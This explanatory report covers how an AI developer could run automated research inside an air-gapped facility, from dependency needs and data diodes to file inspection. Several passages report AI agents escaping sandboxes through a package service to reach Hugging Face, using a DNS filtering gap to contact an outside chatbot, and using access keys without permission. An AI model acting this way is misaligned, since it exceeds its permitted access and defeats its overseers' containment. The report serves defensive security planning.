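# Running automated AI research in an air-gapped facility: packages, data and compute

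## What an air gap is and why automated research strains it

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between two computer systems, so data crosses only by deliberate, controlled transfer. Governments and armed forces use air gaps to protect some of their most sensitive computers. AI developers have a reason to do the same for their frontier weights, the learned parameters of a developer's most capable model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. But these models increasingly do the developer's own research. In automated AI research, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running programs and other tools) do most of the reading, coding, experimenting and analysis. An air gap makes this harder because most of the agents' tools are built to use an internet connection.

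An agent running on frontier weights might be testing a new training method when its script fails because a library for reading one data format is not installed. On an ordinary network, the agent runs one install command. The installer contacts a public package index and downloads the library, its dependencies (the other packages it needs to run), and their dependencies. Half a minute later the script runs. An agent may do this many times a day without anyone noticing.

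A sealed facility, the site that holds the frontier weights, has by design no network connection to the outside. When the same agent works there, its install command fails because it cannot reach the index. If the facility keeps an offline mirror, a complete or selected copy of the index that is stored inside and never connects to the original, the installer can use that instead and the agent loses no time. If the mirror lacks the library, the result is a miss, which is a request for something that the stores inside do not hold.

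When the agent needs a library that isn't in the facility, people have to bring it in. Someone outside first has to learn what the agent needs, and even that short message may have to pass export review, the check on everything that goes out. Someone then downloads the library and its dependencies, and staff at the import station, the checkpoint for incoming files, scan, verify and approve them before they go in. If the person outside overlooked a dependency, the whole process starts again. If each round takes a day, the agent waits nearly three thousand times as long as it would if getting the library took half a minute.

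People who work in such places learn to plan around the wait and do another task meanwhile. Agents can do that too, but they finish those tasks faster, and a developer can run many agents at once, each with its own misses. The human steps at the boundary don't speed up to match. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that raising the security of its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Those costs and delays come from much more than disconnection, and they include a two-week halt to parts of the company's training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold after the halt.

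### Three degrees of separation

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an arrangement in which systems have no physical connection and any logical connection between them works only by hand, under human control. For example, a person might carry a disk across a room from computer A to computer B. The wording is a little dated. On a mailing list for the industry that issues website security certificates, Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied to a colleague's suggestion to add "or wirelessly" to the bar on physical connections.

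In practice, facilities vary in how strictly they separate themselves. The strictest have no outside connection, and everything that enters comes on media that a person carries through the import station.

Others allow a one-way link inward through a data diode, which is hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Files can stream in all day, and a mirror inside can receive fresh packages every night without anyone carrying a disk. On Shirey's wording this is not strictly an air gap, since there is a cable and the transfer runs automatically. But it does share the property that matters most for protecting weights, which is that machines inside cannot send anything out through the link, not even a query or a notice that a file arrived damaged.

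The loosest arrangement is a filtered two-way connection, in which a firewall or similar filter passes only approved kinds of traffic. Software teams often set one up as a package proxy, a server that looks like an offline mirror but fetches missing packages from the internet on request. For the agent with the missing library, this is almost as good as the open internet.

It is also a live path: a connection over which a system inside can send a request out and receive an answer, however heavily filtered. Carried media and a one-way link inward both rule that out. A filter cannot, because every request it passes contains something the sender chose, if only the name of a package and the moment of asking. The filter is also software, and software has flaws. (Two one-way links pointing in opposite directions, with a program to match answers to requests, make a live path again, whatever the hardware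 is called.)

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real version of the case above. Test environments without internet access could still install software through an internal package service that was itself online. Agents used that service to get out of the test environments and eventually reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

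OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes the response, which is to train and evaluate frontier models in offline environments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the company's top models now train on a cached copy of the web, a saved and indexed collection of pages that agents search and browse instead of the internet. OpenAI then had its own agents attack the new boundary, and they found holes, including new paths to the internet. Those paths could exist only if the tested environments still had some connection to the internet, so software was keeping them offline, which is weaker protection than an air gap.

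Buyers meet the same confusion in the market, where no one enforces a definition. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* uses the strict sense, in which the computer is physically segregated and data moves on removable media. BlastWave's *Air Gap*, a security vendor's glossary entry, widens it to "physical or logical separation", and logical separation can mean only rules in a device that stays connected to both networks. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?*, from another vendor, quotes a US government definition that requires physical separation, yet also lists "operational air gaps", in which firewalls and encrypted tunnels regulate the traffic "while maintaining some connectivity". Vendors probably stretch the term because customers want the reassurance of a gap along with automatic updates and remote support. A firewall of this kind may be good security for a factory, but it still leaves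 a live path, which a buyer can identify by asking whether any machine inside can send a request out and get a reply.

### Who the separation is meant to stop

The obvious adversary is a foreign state that breaks in from outside. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND judged it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. An air gap prevents the easiest form of that attack, in which the intruder works from a desk abroad, tries again after each failure, and copies the stolen files out over the same connection. Other attacks remain possible, and RAND's list of 38 ways to attack weights includes gaining digital access to air-gapped networks, intercepting signals that equipment leaks, tampering with suppliers and armed break-in.

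A state may find it easier to recruit someone who already works at the facility. The experts RAND consulted put the chance that a top state operation succeeds through bribery at more than 80 per cent, and at 60 to 80 per cent for criminal groups and more routine state operations. These estimates are for an average technology company with basic defences, and they count a real step towards stealing the weights as success, even if the theft is incomplete. An air gap stops an insider from quietly uploading files from a desk. The insider has to carry something past a guard instead, which helps only if the facility also controls what media people can take out.

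Software running inside the air gap can also be a threat. The missing library might contain hostile code, planted by its author or by someone who hijacked the author's account. Behind an air gap that code can still corrupt an experiment, but it cannot send data out or fetch further instructions. The agents could be a threat too. Shirey defines an inside attack as one by an authorised entity that uses its access in ways its authoriser did not approve, and the entity need not be human. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry task force on protecting weights, argued that developers should treat their AIs as a new type of insider threat. Thiergart did not think any design could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but argued that strong containment would gain time. The 2026 incident supports the warning about insiders, since the agents had legitimate access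 to the package service and misused it.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how much isolation is enough still uses a scale from the 2024 RAND report. Each security level (SL) is defined by the attacker a system should be able to withstand, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | What it asks of the surroundings of the weights |
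|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption in storage and across untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Storage on servers only; access from the internal network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central locations, dedicated machines, and interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate systems with a few defined connections; hardware limits on the rate of output |
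| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices that never release the weights |

RAND knew of no existing version of the tamper-proof devices and envisioned them mainly for serving customers. It expected training, and part or all of the research environment, to be inside the isolated network, so the agent that is missing a library falls under the strictest rules on the scale.

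Those rules mostly restrict what leaves the facility. Extracting information, even on paper, should be rare, and several people must review and approve it. Each storage device that leaves can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and all channels together may carry out no more than 50 gigabytes a month. RAND put frontier models in the range of terabytes, so a thief who captured the entire allowance would need 40 months to remove a two-terabyte model. External connections are allowed only for uses critical to production, and everyone else works with the system on site.

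RAND set no similar limit on what comes in, but incoming software must be trusted. At SL5, all software must come from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. RAND noted that even at SL4, popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies. Read literally, these requirements would keep out much of the software that AI research runs on, including the agent's library, even if the transfer were instant.

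The experts behind the scale agreed about its lower end but disagreed about the top. Some thought SL3 would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. A year later Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* judged that, on the default path, SL5 would probably arrive later than automated AI research. The order matters because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements, names a developer close to fully automating its research as a primary user of SL5.

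An air gap protects a model's weights much better than it protects what the model discovers. The scale's monthly limit in gigabytes protects weights because they are enormous, but it does very little for a research idea that fits in a few lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds a separate set of five levels for such ideas, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation.

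### Three questions for every need

Whether research can continue behind an air gap depends on what it needs from outside. The facility can store some things ahead of time. When it can't, some work can wait for a transfer, but other work needs an immediate answer from outside.

A software library can be stored inside the facility in advance if somebody foresees the need for it. A paper published this morning could not have been stored yesterday, but the work can usually wait for the next delivery. An experiment on outside equipment may need immediate replies if each step depends on the reply to the one before. Only this last kind of need requires a live connection to the outside.

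Developers can easily overestimate how much work needs an immediate reply, because on an ordinary network everything arrives immediately whether or not it has to. An agent that looks up the same online manual twenty times an hour could use a stored copy equally well. Whether work can tolerate a delay also depends on how long the delay is, since work that can wait an hour may be worthless after a week. If the research does need an immediate reply, the developer can drop that piece of work, move it to a site that does not hold the weights, or open a live path and accept that the facility no longer has an air gap.

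## Listing what the research needs from outside

A developer can list what the research needs from outside by following one recorded run and noting each request that leaves the machine. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of such a run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one data-centre GPU (a chip used to train AI models) to make a small open model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, better at writing code. Claude had full internet access but was given no starter code, training data or settings. After 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, the small model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had risen from 0 to 37.3 per cent.

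### One run from start to finish

Early in the run, the agent searched the web for a collection of coding exercises called Magicoder. Its query included the name, so it already knew from its training what it wanted. A stored copy of web pages, like the one OpenAI now trains on, can answer that kind of query. OpenAI offers customers something similar. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, quotes a help page on an "offline web search" setting that has ChatGPT use indexed and cached pages. Papers are small files that rarely change after publication, but new ones appear every day, and nobody can predict their titles.

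Rank and colleagues set the research question in advance. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents have to come up with an idea as well as test it, starting from a code repository, a description of the goal and the scores of existing methods. A sealed facility could hold all of that, but it would not have a paper published last week by a rival laboratory that already answers the question. An agent that doesn't know about the paper may waste days, so new papers are worth delivering often.

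The agent then wrote its training script, including a filter that dropped any exercise resembling one of the test problems. At this stage an agent mostly looks up how to call a function or what a setting does. Manuals change with every software release, but the agent needs only the manual for the version the facility has installed, so whoever stores a package can store its manual too.

*ResearchEnvBench* (2026) tests only the installation of dependencies. The agent starts in a container (an isolated software environment) that has GPU drivers but none of the packages a given research repository needs, and must get the repository's training programs to run. Most repositories list their packages, so staff can fetch them before the repository goes in, but the lists are often incomplete. *InnovatorBench* (2025), whose 20 tasks come from 14 published papers, supplies a prepared environment and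 recommends leaving it unchanged, but lets agents install missing packages.

The agent trained on 203,178 examples. The model's weights take up about 8 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of four billion parameters. Both the examples and the weights are fixed, so a facility can copy them in ahead of time if somebody picks the right files. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) gives agents the paper, repository, dataset and scores to beat for each of 48 tasks, which is easy to arrange when the designers know the tasks in advance.

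One request was much harder to foresee. With less than four hours left, the agent could not evaluate its trained model because a small configuration file was missing. It learned the file's name from the error message and downloaded the file from Hugging Face with one command. A sealed facility would have lacked the file if it had copied only the weights instead of the model's whole repository. With a day's wait for new files, the run would have ended before the file arrived.

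Training took up most of the run and needed nothing new from outside. The first attempt alone ran for 5 hours 43 minutes before it timed out. In *FML-bench* (2026), a full run has 100 experiments of up to 40 minutes each on one GPU, or nearly three days if they all take that long.

Those hours need no outside connection only if the GPUs, scheduling software and logs are all inside. *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives OpenAI's explanation that it cannot yet physically disconnect its whole infrastructure because running and monitoring experiments still requires outside connections. This is probably due more to where OpenAI's machines and control software are located than to the research itself, but moving them would be a large job.

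Scoring can also require an outside model. Rank and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to judge creative writing and health advice. A sealed facility can use its own model instead, but its scores then won't be exactly comparable with published ones. Writing the paper requires little from outside except references and templates, and the finished paper goes to export review.

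The table sorts each need into store, wait or immediate. The sizes are rough.

| Need | Typical size | How often it changes | Can staff foresee it? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and web pages | Kilobytes to megabytes each | Old ones rarely; new ones appear daily | By topic, not by title | Store; new ones can wait |
| Software manuals | Kilobytes to megabytes | With each release | Yes, from the installed packages | Store |
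| Packages and dependencies | Kilobytes to gigabytes | Every few weeks for popular ones | Mostly, from repositories' own lists | Store; the rest can wait |
| Public datasets | Megabytes to terabytes | Rarely after release | The well-known ones | Store; the rest can wait |
| Open models for comparison | Gigabytes to terabytes | Old ones rarely; new ones appear often | The well-known ones | Store; new ones can wait |
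| Configuration files that belong to a model | Kilobytes | With the model | Only by copying whole repositories | Store |
| Starting training runs and reading logs | Kilobytes per command; logs grow constantly | Constantly | No | Immediate, but from inside if the compute is inside |
| Scores from a judge model | Kilobytes per answer | Whenever the provider updates the model | Yes | Store an open judge; immediate if only a hosted one will do |
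| Tests on live websites or rivals' hosted models | Kilobytes per exchange | Constantly | No | Immediate |
| Usage statistics, update checks, licence checks | Bytes to kilobytes | At every start | Yes | Switch off or answer from inside |
| References and templates for the write-up | Kilobytes to megabytes | Rarely | Yes | Store |

The need to test on live outside systems is the hardest to remove. A developer can't bring a rival's hosted model inside, because the rival keeps the weights, and a real website changes in response to what an agent does on it. The developer can often run these tests from a separate site that holds no frontier weights, but not when the frontier model itself is being tested, for example on how well it handles real websites. The model can learn much of that skill from cached pages, but they can only reproduce responses that someone recorded.

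### Connections that are only habits

Many programs contact a server for reasons unrelated to the research. Some send usage statistics to their makers or check for updates, and commercial ones may confirm a licence each time they start. Tools that load open models commonly check the hosting site for a newer version, even when a complete copy is on disk. Experiment trackers upload results to a website so colleagues can view them from home.

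These habits can waste a lot of an agent's time on a disconnected machine. A program may wait for a reply until it times out before continuing. If an agent starts a hundred runs and each one waits 30 seconds, the waits add up to 50 minutes. Other programs stop with an error that makes it look as if something they need is missing, and the agent spends time investigating a problem that one setting would have fixed.

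Much of this software has an offline setting, and some vendors supply a licence server that customers can run themselves. The simplest way to find the remaining outside dependencies is to install everything on a test machine, unplug the network, run a typical task and see what breaks. Whatever still fails with all the offline settings on probably needs something from outside.

### How agents do without the internet

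Tests of research agents differ widely in how much internet access they allow. PostTrainBench is among the most open. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) also allows internet access but supplies research libraries, and gives the agent 60 minutes and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce one figure from a paper. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the agent starts with ready-made training and data-preparation scripts. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) has the strictest rule. It disables networking, preinstalls every package and adds a small local library of references for eight tasks.

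Internet access can make a test of agents unfair, because they could look up published solutions. Some agents in PostTrainBench also downloaded a finished model instead of training one, and some generated data with access keys they had found and had no permission to use.

None of this shows a developer how much a connection is worth. The early tests that later ones build on were designed instead to measure how well agents do technical work. MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions, PaperBench uses the replication of papers, and RE-Bench uses research engineering tasks.

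The best controlled evidence comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026). Five models attempted 26 engineering tasks, six of them in machine learning, eight times with web search and eight times without. The search covered a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026. Access to search raised the average score by 0.003 (95 per cent interval −0.011 to 0.018) on a scale where 1 is the estimated ceiling. Agents searched in only 13 per cent of the runs that allowed it, so the researchers told two models to study prior work before writing any code. On five tasks, those agents searched in 79 of 80 runs, but they scored the same as agents given the instruction without web access.

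In a review of 363 agent runs that used the web, what the agents found changed the final product in 110. But of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached a final product, 132 also turned up in the same model's runs without search. The useful finds were mostly small facts about the tools the agents were using. For example, one agent that had already planned its GPU code looked up the exact syntax of an instruction and had a faster working version nine minutes later.

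This is encouraging for a sealed facility, but it covers only part of what the facility needs to know. Cole and colleagues accepted only tasks that leave substantial engineering to do after an agent has adapted public work, which tends to exclude tasks that a good search could settle. Agents couldn't download packages, code, data or models, with or without search. Some tried from the command line, and every attempt failed, so the result only shows how being able to read online material affects agents that already have their tools.

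Even so, the tasks included further training of small language models, much the same job for which Rank and colleagues gave agents full internet access. Across the machine-learning tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed an average of 60 per cent of the gap between the starting solution and the estimated ceiling. Agents with a good stock of files can evidently do this kind of research without a live connection.

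There is a little evidence on how much access to outside models helps. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gave agents a tool for finding models on Hugging Face and tested them on 29 MLE-bench competitions, in runs of up to six hours. Measured against human competitors, the tool raised agents running on one model by 1.9 percentile points, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, and agents running on another by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment varied the search tool but not the network connection, so it provides little evidence about what happens when an agent can't get a model at all.

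Agents may also perform worse if they never train on the live web. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), small agents trained on static or simulated web data did worse than those trained on the live web, although the agents differed in other ways too. But in *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model entirely on prepared questions and recorded research sessions, and it was competitive with 30-billion-parameter systems trained through heavy online reinforcement learning. A sealed facility could import such recordings like any other dataset, but someone has to make them first, presumably on a connected machine.

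Nobody seems to have published the most important comparison for planning a sealed facility, which would have the same agents do the same research with and without the ability to download packages, data and models. A developer could partly answer this from its own logs by counting how many of last month's downloads a given stock of files would have covered.

### Agents as users of a closed library

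Agents can request far more material than a person working in a closed library, who may ask for a few things a day. Cole and colleagues let each run make up to 50 searches and 100 page requests, so a thousand agents at that limit would send 150,000 requests in a single round of tasks. A stored web can handle that volume because no person has to review each request. Only requests for files it lacks reach the import station. Many of these will probably be for the same file, since copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, as the overlap between runs with and without search suggests. A missing file may therefore hold up hundreds of agents until a single delivery lets them continue.

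A fast worker also loses more output by waiting, as would have happened to the agent that took only nine minutes to turn a line of documentation into working code.

Agents can also write a missing tool themselves, which few people have time to do. In Cole and colleagues' aircraft task, agents could not run the simulator that would grade their designs, but they could write their own models of the physics. Only one of 112 attempts, by Fable 5.2, produced a design that reached the estimated ceiling. Replacing a missing library for reading one data format is a much smaller job, especially if the agent needs only two or three of its functions.

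A replacement can work on everything the agent thought to try and still fail elsewhere. In the same benchmark, about one in seven software attempts passed every check on the cases the agents could see but scored zero on hidden ones. Another agent, working on fault detection in machine bearings, tuned its model on a simulator it had built, but the simulator was far easier than the machines in the final test. A home-made statistics package with a subtle bug could produce wrong results that look normal. Even a correct replacement can cause trouble if it scores answers slightly differently from the standard package, because nobody can then compare the results with published ones.

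An agent can't invent real measurements or reconstruct the trained weights of someone else's model from a description, so these have to come from outside. A facility with limited import capacity should therefore probably use it for data and models before small utilities.

Software written in-house has a security advantage because no outsider wrote it. RAND's strictest level allows software from inside the organisation, which, read literally, includes code written by an agent. But the advantage is small if the developer also regards its agents as possible insider threats, and someone still has to review the code.

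An agent that can't get what it needs may also try to get around the boundary. 林 describes a case from 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI research agent was searching for information about a person. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to question an outside chatbot. The training job kept running for about two and a half hours after monitoring had raised the alarm and staff had begun investigating. An air gap closes that route, but the facility should still give agents a place to file requests, because an agent that can't report what it's missing can only try substitutes and workarounds.

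## Building the way in: one-way links, media and inspection

Staff can bring packages, papers and datasets into a sealed facility on a disk or through a one-way link, and either way the import station has to check them first. The choice between disk and link can change the transfer time by days for a starting stock of a petabyte (a thousand terabytes), but it hardly matters when an agent is waiting for one missing library, because the checks take up nearly all of that wait.

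### How a one-way link works

A fibre-optic connection usually has two strands of glass, one for each direction, and the equipment at each end has both a light source and a light detector. A one-way link has a single strand, with a light source outside the facility and a detector inside. Nothing inside can put light into the fibre, so no data can leave through it.

Germany's information security office, BSI (2026), certified one such device, the Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE. It is a small sealed module containing a photodiode, which turns light into an electrical signal. The module has no settings and returns no error messages or replies. It runs no software, so an attacker has very little to exploit.

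Most network software depends on replies, though. When a computer downloads a file, it confirms each batch of data, and the sender resends any batch that isn't confirmed. Over a one-way link, no confirmation can reach the sender, so it would stop waiting and close the connection. Some network equipment also shuts a connection down when no light comes back, so engineers have to turn that feature off.

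To get round this, a computer at each end handles the two-way conversation on its own side. A library that has passed inspection would travel like this:

1. The sending computer, at the import station, receives the library over an ordinary connection and confirms every batch itself.
2. It cuts the file into numbered blocks and adds repair blocks, which let the receiver reconstruct lost ones. It also adds a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
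3. It sends all the blocks through the fibre at a steady rate without waiting for replies.
4. The receiving computer, inside the facility, collects the blocks, reconstructs any that are missing and calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the file is intact.
5. The receiving computer puts the library in the offline mirror, where an agent's install command finds it over an ordinary two-way connection.

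*Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a guide from the vendor Owl Cyber Defense, describes this arrangement as ending the protocol on the sending side and resuming it on the receiving side.

The repair blocks let the receiver calculate missing data from the data that arrived. For example, if the sender follows the numbers 5 and 7 with their sum, 12, a receiver that misses the 7 can recover it by subtracting 5 from 12. Practical error-correcting codes do this on a larger scale. With a suitable code, a sender can turn 1,000 blocks into 1,100, which takes a tenth longer to transmit but lets the receiver rebuild the file even if any 100 blocks are lost.

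If 101 blocks go missing, the file is lost and the sender receives no notice. To guard against this, the sending computer can repeat each transmission later and include a numbered list of everything it has sent, so that staff inside know what failed to arrive. Losses often happen because the receiving computer can't write data to disk as fast as it comes in. Since it can't signal the sender to slow down, operators have to set a safe speed in advance.

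Machines inside the facility can't request files through a one-way link, so the link works best with a standing order. For example, the import station might agree to send every new release of 5,000 chosen packages as it appears. A request for anything else has to leave the facility by another route.

### How long a transfer takes

The module that BSI certified carries 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). It passed at EAL 7, the highest of seven levels in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The testing laboratory concluded that it resists attackers with high attack potential, provided the owner installs and protects it as instructed. Other certified diodes have passed less demanding evaluations. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, passed one at EAL 4 with a stricter vulnerability test added (*Advenica Data Diode DD1G Gen 2*, 2026).

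NATO's product catalogue entry *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode V3 FFHDD3* lists a rugged diode in 1 and 10 Gbit/s versions. The Dutch intelligence service has certified it for information up to Cosmic Top Secret, NATO's highest classification. Patton, a network equipment maker, announced a faster diode that reaches 100 Gbit/s by combining four 25 Gbit/s channels. The company says the device supports US government guidance on secure networks, which is a weaker assurance than an independent certificate. A developer that wants certified parts at 100 Gbit/s could run ten 10 Gbit/s links in parallel.

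The table gives transfer times at full line rate, with no allowance for repair blocks or repeats.

| Amount of data | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 gigabytes (the weights of a small open model) | 64 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 terabytes | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
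| 1 petabyte | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours |

Real transfers take longer. Adding 10% more data for repair blocks increases the time to send a petabyte at 10 Gbit/s from 9.3 days to just over 10, and sending everything twice doubles it. Even so, a single 10 Gbit/s link can carry about 100 terabytes a day, probably far more than the new papers and packages a facility would want daily. Speed matters mainly when first stocking the facility and when transferring very large datasets.

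### Carrying disks instead

Hard drives work well for large deliveries. A big drive holds about 20 terabytes, so 50 of them hold a petabyte. Each reads at roughly 250 megabytes per second, so staff who read all 50 at once can copy the petabyte in about 22 hours, the same time a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take. Filling the drives outside beforehand takes at least as long again, but staff need no special hardware.

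Small deliveries take longer by disk than over a one-way link. A missing library might cross the link in less than a second, but a person has to copy it to a disk, walk it to the door, sign it in and load it. Staff will naturally save up requests and carry them in together, so the agent has to wait for the next trip.

It isn't obvious whether a removable disk or a diode is more secure. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, treats a disk as a temporary connection between two systems and a diode as a permanent one. A temporary connection gives attackers less opportunity because it exists only while someone is using the disk. But it also tends to have weaker filtering and record-keeping unless the organisation adds these controls, and the agency warns that passing media between systems effectively removes or bridges the air gap.

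A drive can also carry data back out. A guard who sees one leave the building can't tell whether it holds last week's deliveries or part of the frontier weights, so the simplest rule is that drives that go in never come out unless shredded. Every drive also contains a small controller that a file scan doesn't examine, whereas a one-way link brings in data without new equipment.

A facility will probably want both, with disks for the first petabyte and a link for the daily flow.

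### Cross-domain systems

Governments use cross-domain systems to move files between networks of different classification. The Australian Signals Directorate defines these as systems that can enforce comprehensive rules on data flow, with a high level of trust, between two or more security domains. A typical one-way version is a diode with inspection equipment on each side. The two-way version has a physically separate path in each direction, each with its own filters.

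However well built, a two-way system can still be a live path, so a sealed facility should copy only the import half.

A cross-domain system ends the incoming connection, extracts the contents, checks or rebuilds them, and starts a new connection on the other side, whereas an ordinary firewall mostly decides which connections to allow and then passes the original traffic along. The cross-domain system lets through only what its rules allow. According to Owl Cyber Defense's guide, designers must also build each filtering function independently, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all, and leave no route around the filters.

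In the United States, an office of the National Security Agency (NSA) maintains the security requirements for the government's cross-domain systems and oversees their testing (NSA, *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*). The main requirements document is the 2021 *Raise the Bar* baseline, with version 4.1 dating from July 2022, according to slides from a Defense Department information centre (CSIAC, 2024). AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reports that its transfer system joined the NSA's approved list after months of laboratory assessment.

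Those requirements cover government systems. A private AI developer could build something simpler but would still face many of the same costs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that running a cross-domain system is likely to cost significantly more than running other systems of similar size, and that organisations often forget to budget for cleared staff, specialist administrators and a secure supply chain. It suggests that an organisation first ask whether it can use an existing system or reduce transfers. A developer would reduce transfers mostly by stocking the facility well at the start.

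### A delivery at the import station

The example below is a delivery containing a PDF research paper, a spreadsheet of training examples, and the library that the agent needs. Most of the checks come from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), which lists detailed controls for files that cross between networks.

Staff first confirm that someone asked for each file and that it came from the publisher's own site or another approved place. They then check its digital signature, which shows who issued the file, and compare its hash with the one the publisher lists. If either check fails, someone may have tampered with the file. Passing both checks doesn't prove the file is safe, because an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account can sign a hostile file.

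The station next unpacks the files, because the library arrives as a compressed archive and a scanner that looks only at the outside of an archive can miss what is in it. The station has to limit the memory and disk space that unpacking uses, since some archives expand to an enormous size and can crash the scanner. It also decrypts any encrypted file and blocks whatever it still can't inspect.

The station then scans the files. It checks that each file's actual type matches its name, because a program can be disguised as a document, and that the type is on the approved list. It runs several antivirus engines, since each misses things the others catch. Because the library contains programs, the station also runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where monitoring tools record whether it changes files or tries to contact the network. A hostile program that does nothing suspicious during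 the test will pass.

Conversion can remove threats that nobody has recognised. The station converts the PDF to plain text and the spreadsheet to comma-separated values, which removes any hidden programs. GCSB's *21.2. Data Import and Export*, part of New Zealand's government security manual, states that converting a file to another format can destroy most malicious active content.

Conversion often removes useful content too. Plain text garbles a paper's equations and drops its figures, so page images may be better for an agent that can read them. The library has to remain a working program, so conversion can't protect it, even though it needs protection more than the paper and the spreadsheet, which were already fairly safe.

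All of these steps are risky because a program has to open a hostile file to check it. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, a paper from the US defence research agency DARPA, Bratus warns that errors in software that receives and validates data create vulnerabilities. A malformed PDF might take control of the machine converting it.

One answer is to assume that attackers will sometimes take over the converting machine, so it stands outside the facility and a separate hardware checker examines its output. *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, from the file-cleaning software vendor Glasswall, calls this "transform and verify" and traces it to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The checker is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular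 task. It lets a file through only if the file has exactly the structure that the simple format allows. An attacker who controls the converting machine can still send false text, but not a malformed file that would attack the next program to open it.

This works only for formats simple enough to describe exactly. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* presents a method for turning a data format's formal grammar into such a circuit, and it uses JSON, a common text format for structured data. The circuit could check a list of training examples in JSON. A software library's archive could pass a check of its structure, but that wouldn't show what the library's code does.

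In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, NCSC and its partners in six other countries reject the common shortcut of bringing untrusted files in through a diode and relying on software on the protected side to make them safe. To count as a cross-domain system, they say, a design must at minimum verify the structure of untrusted content in hardware. But they accept a plain diode for bringing hard-to-inspect data, such as network logs, into an isolated monitoring network. A developer could similarly put large, poorly checked datasets in a separate zone from the frontier weights.

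In the last step, files that raised an alarm wait in quarantine until a reviewer decides whether to release them. The station sends the rest through the one-way link and records the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) recommends that the log include who authorised each transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. For secret networks, it also recommends that staff verify the whole log at least monthly.

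British guidance on this is changing. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) argues against treating the boundary as a single appliance that eliminates risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the agency now describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in the data step by step, and that it is phasing out its earlier import and export patterns. *Cyber security*, a May 2026 bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that NCSC had promised new template patterns but not yet published them. A developer that designs an import station from the older documents should expect to revise it.

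### Inspection usually sets the pace

Checking software takes far longer than transferring it. Suppose a facility wants 10,000 packages that average 10 megabytes each. All 100 gigabytes can cross a 10-gigabit link in 80 seconds. If each package spends five minutes in the sandbox, testing takes 35 days on one machine or about eight hours on a hundred. If a person then spends ten minutes reviewing each package, the reviews take nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work.

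The minutes per package are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if both figures are ten times too high. The hundred machines would then need 50 minutes and the reviewer would need a month.

More machines can speed up the tests, but speeding up the human review requires a different rule. The Australian controls require review of suspicious files but do not require a person to approve every clean one. If 2 per cent of the packages raise an alarm, the review time falls from ten months to about 33 hours. However, a hostile package that looks clean gets in without anyone having read it. RAND's strictest level also requires extremely reliable sources, so a developer that follows it would have to have people decide which publishers to trust.

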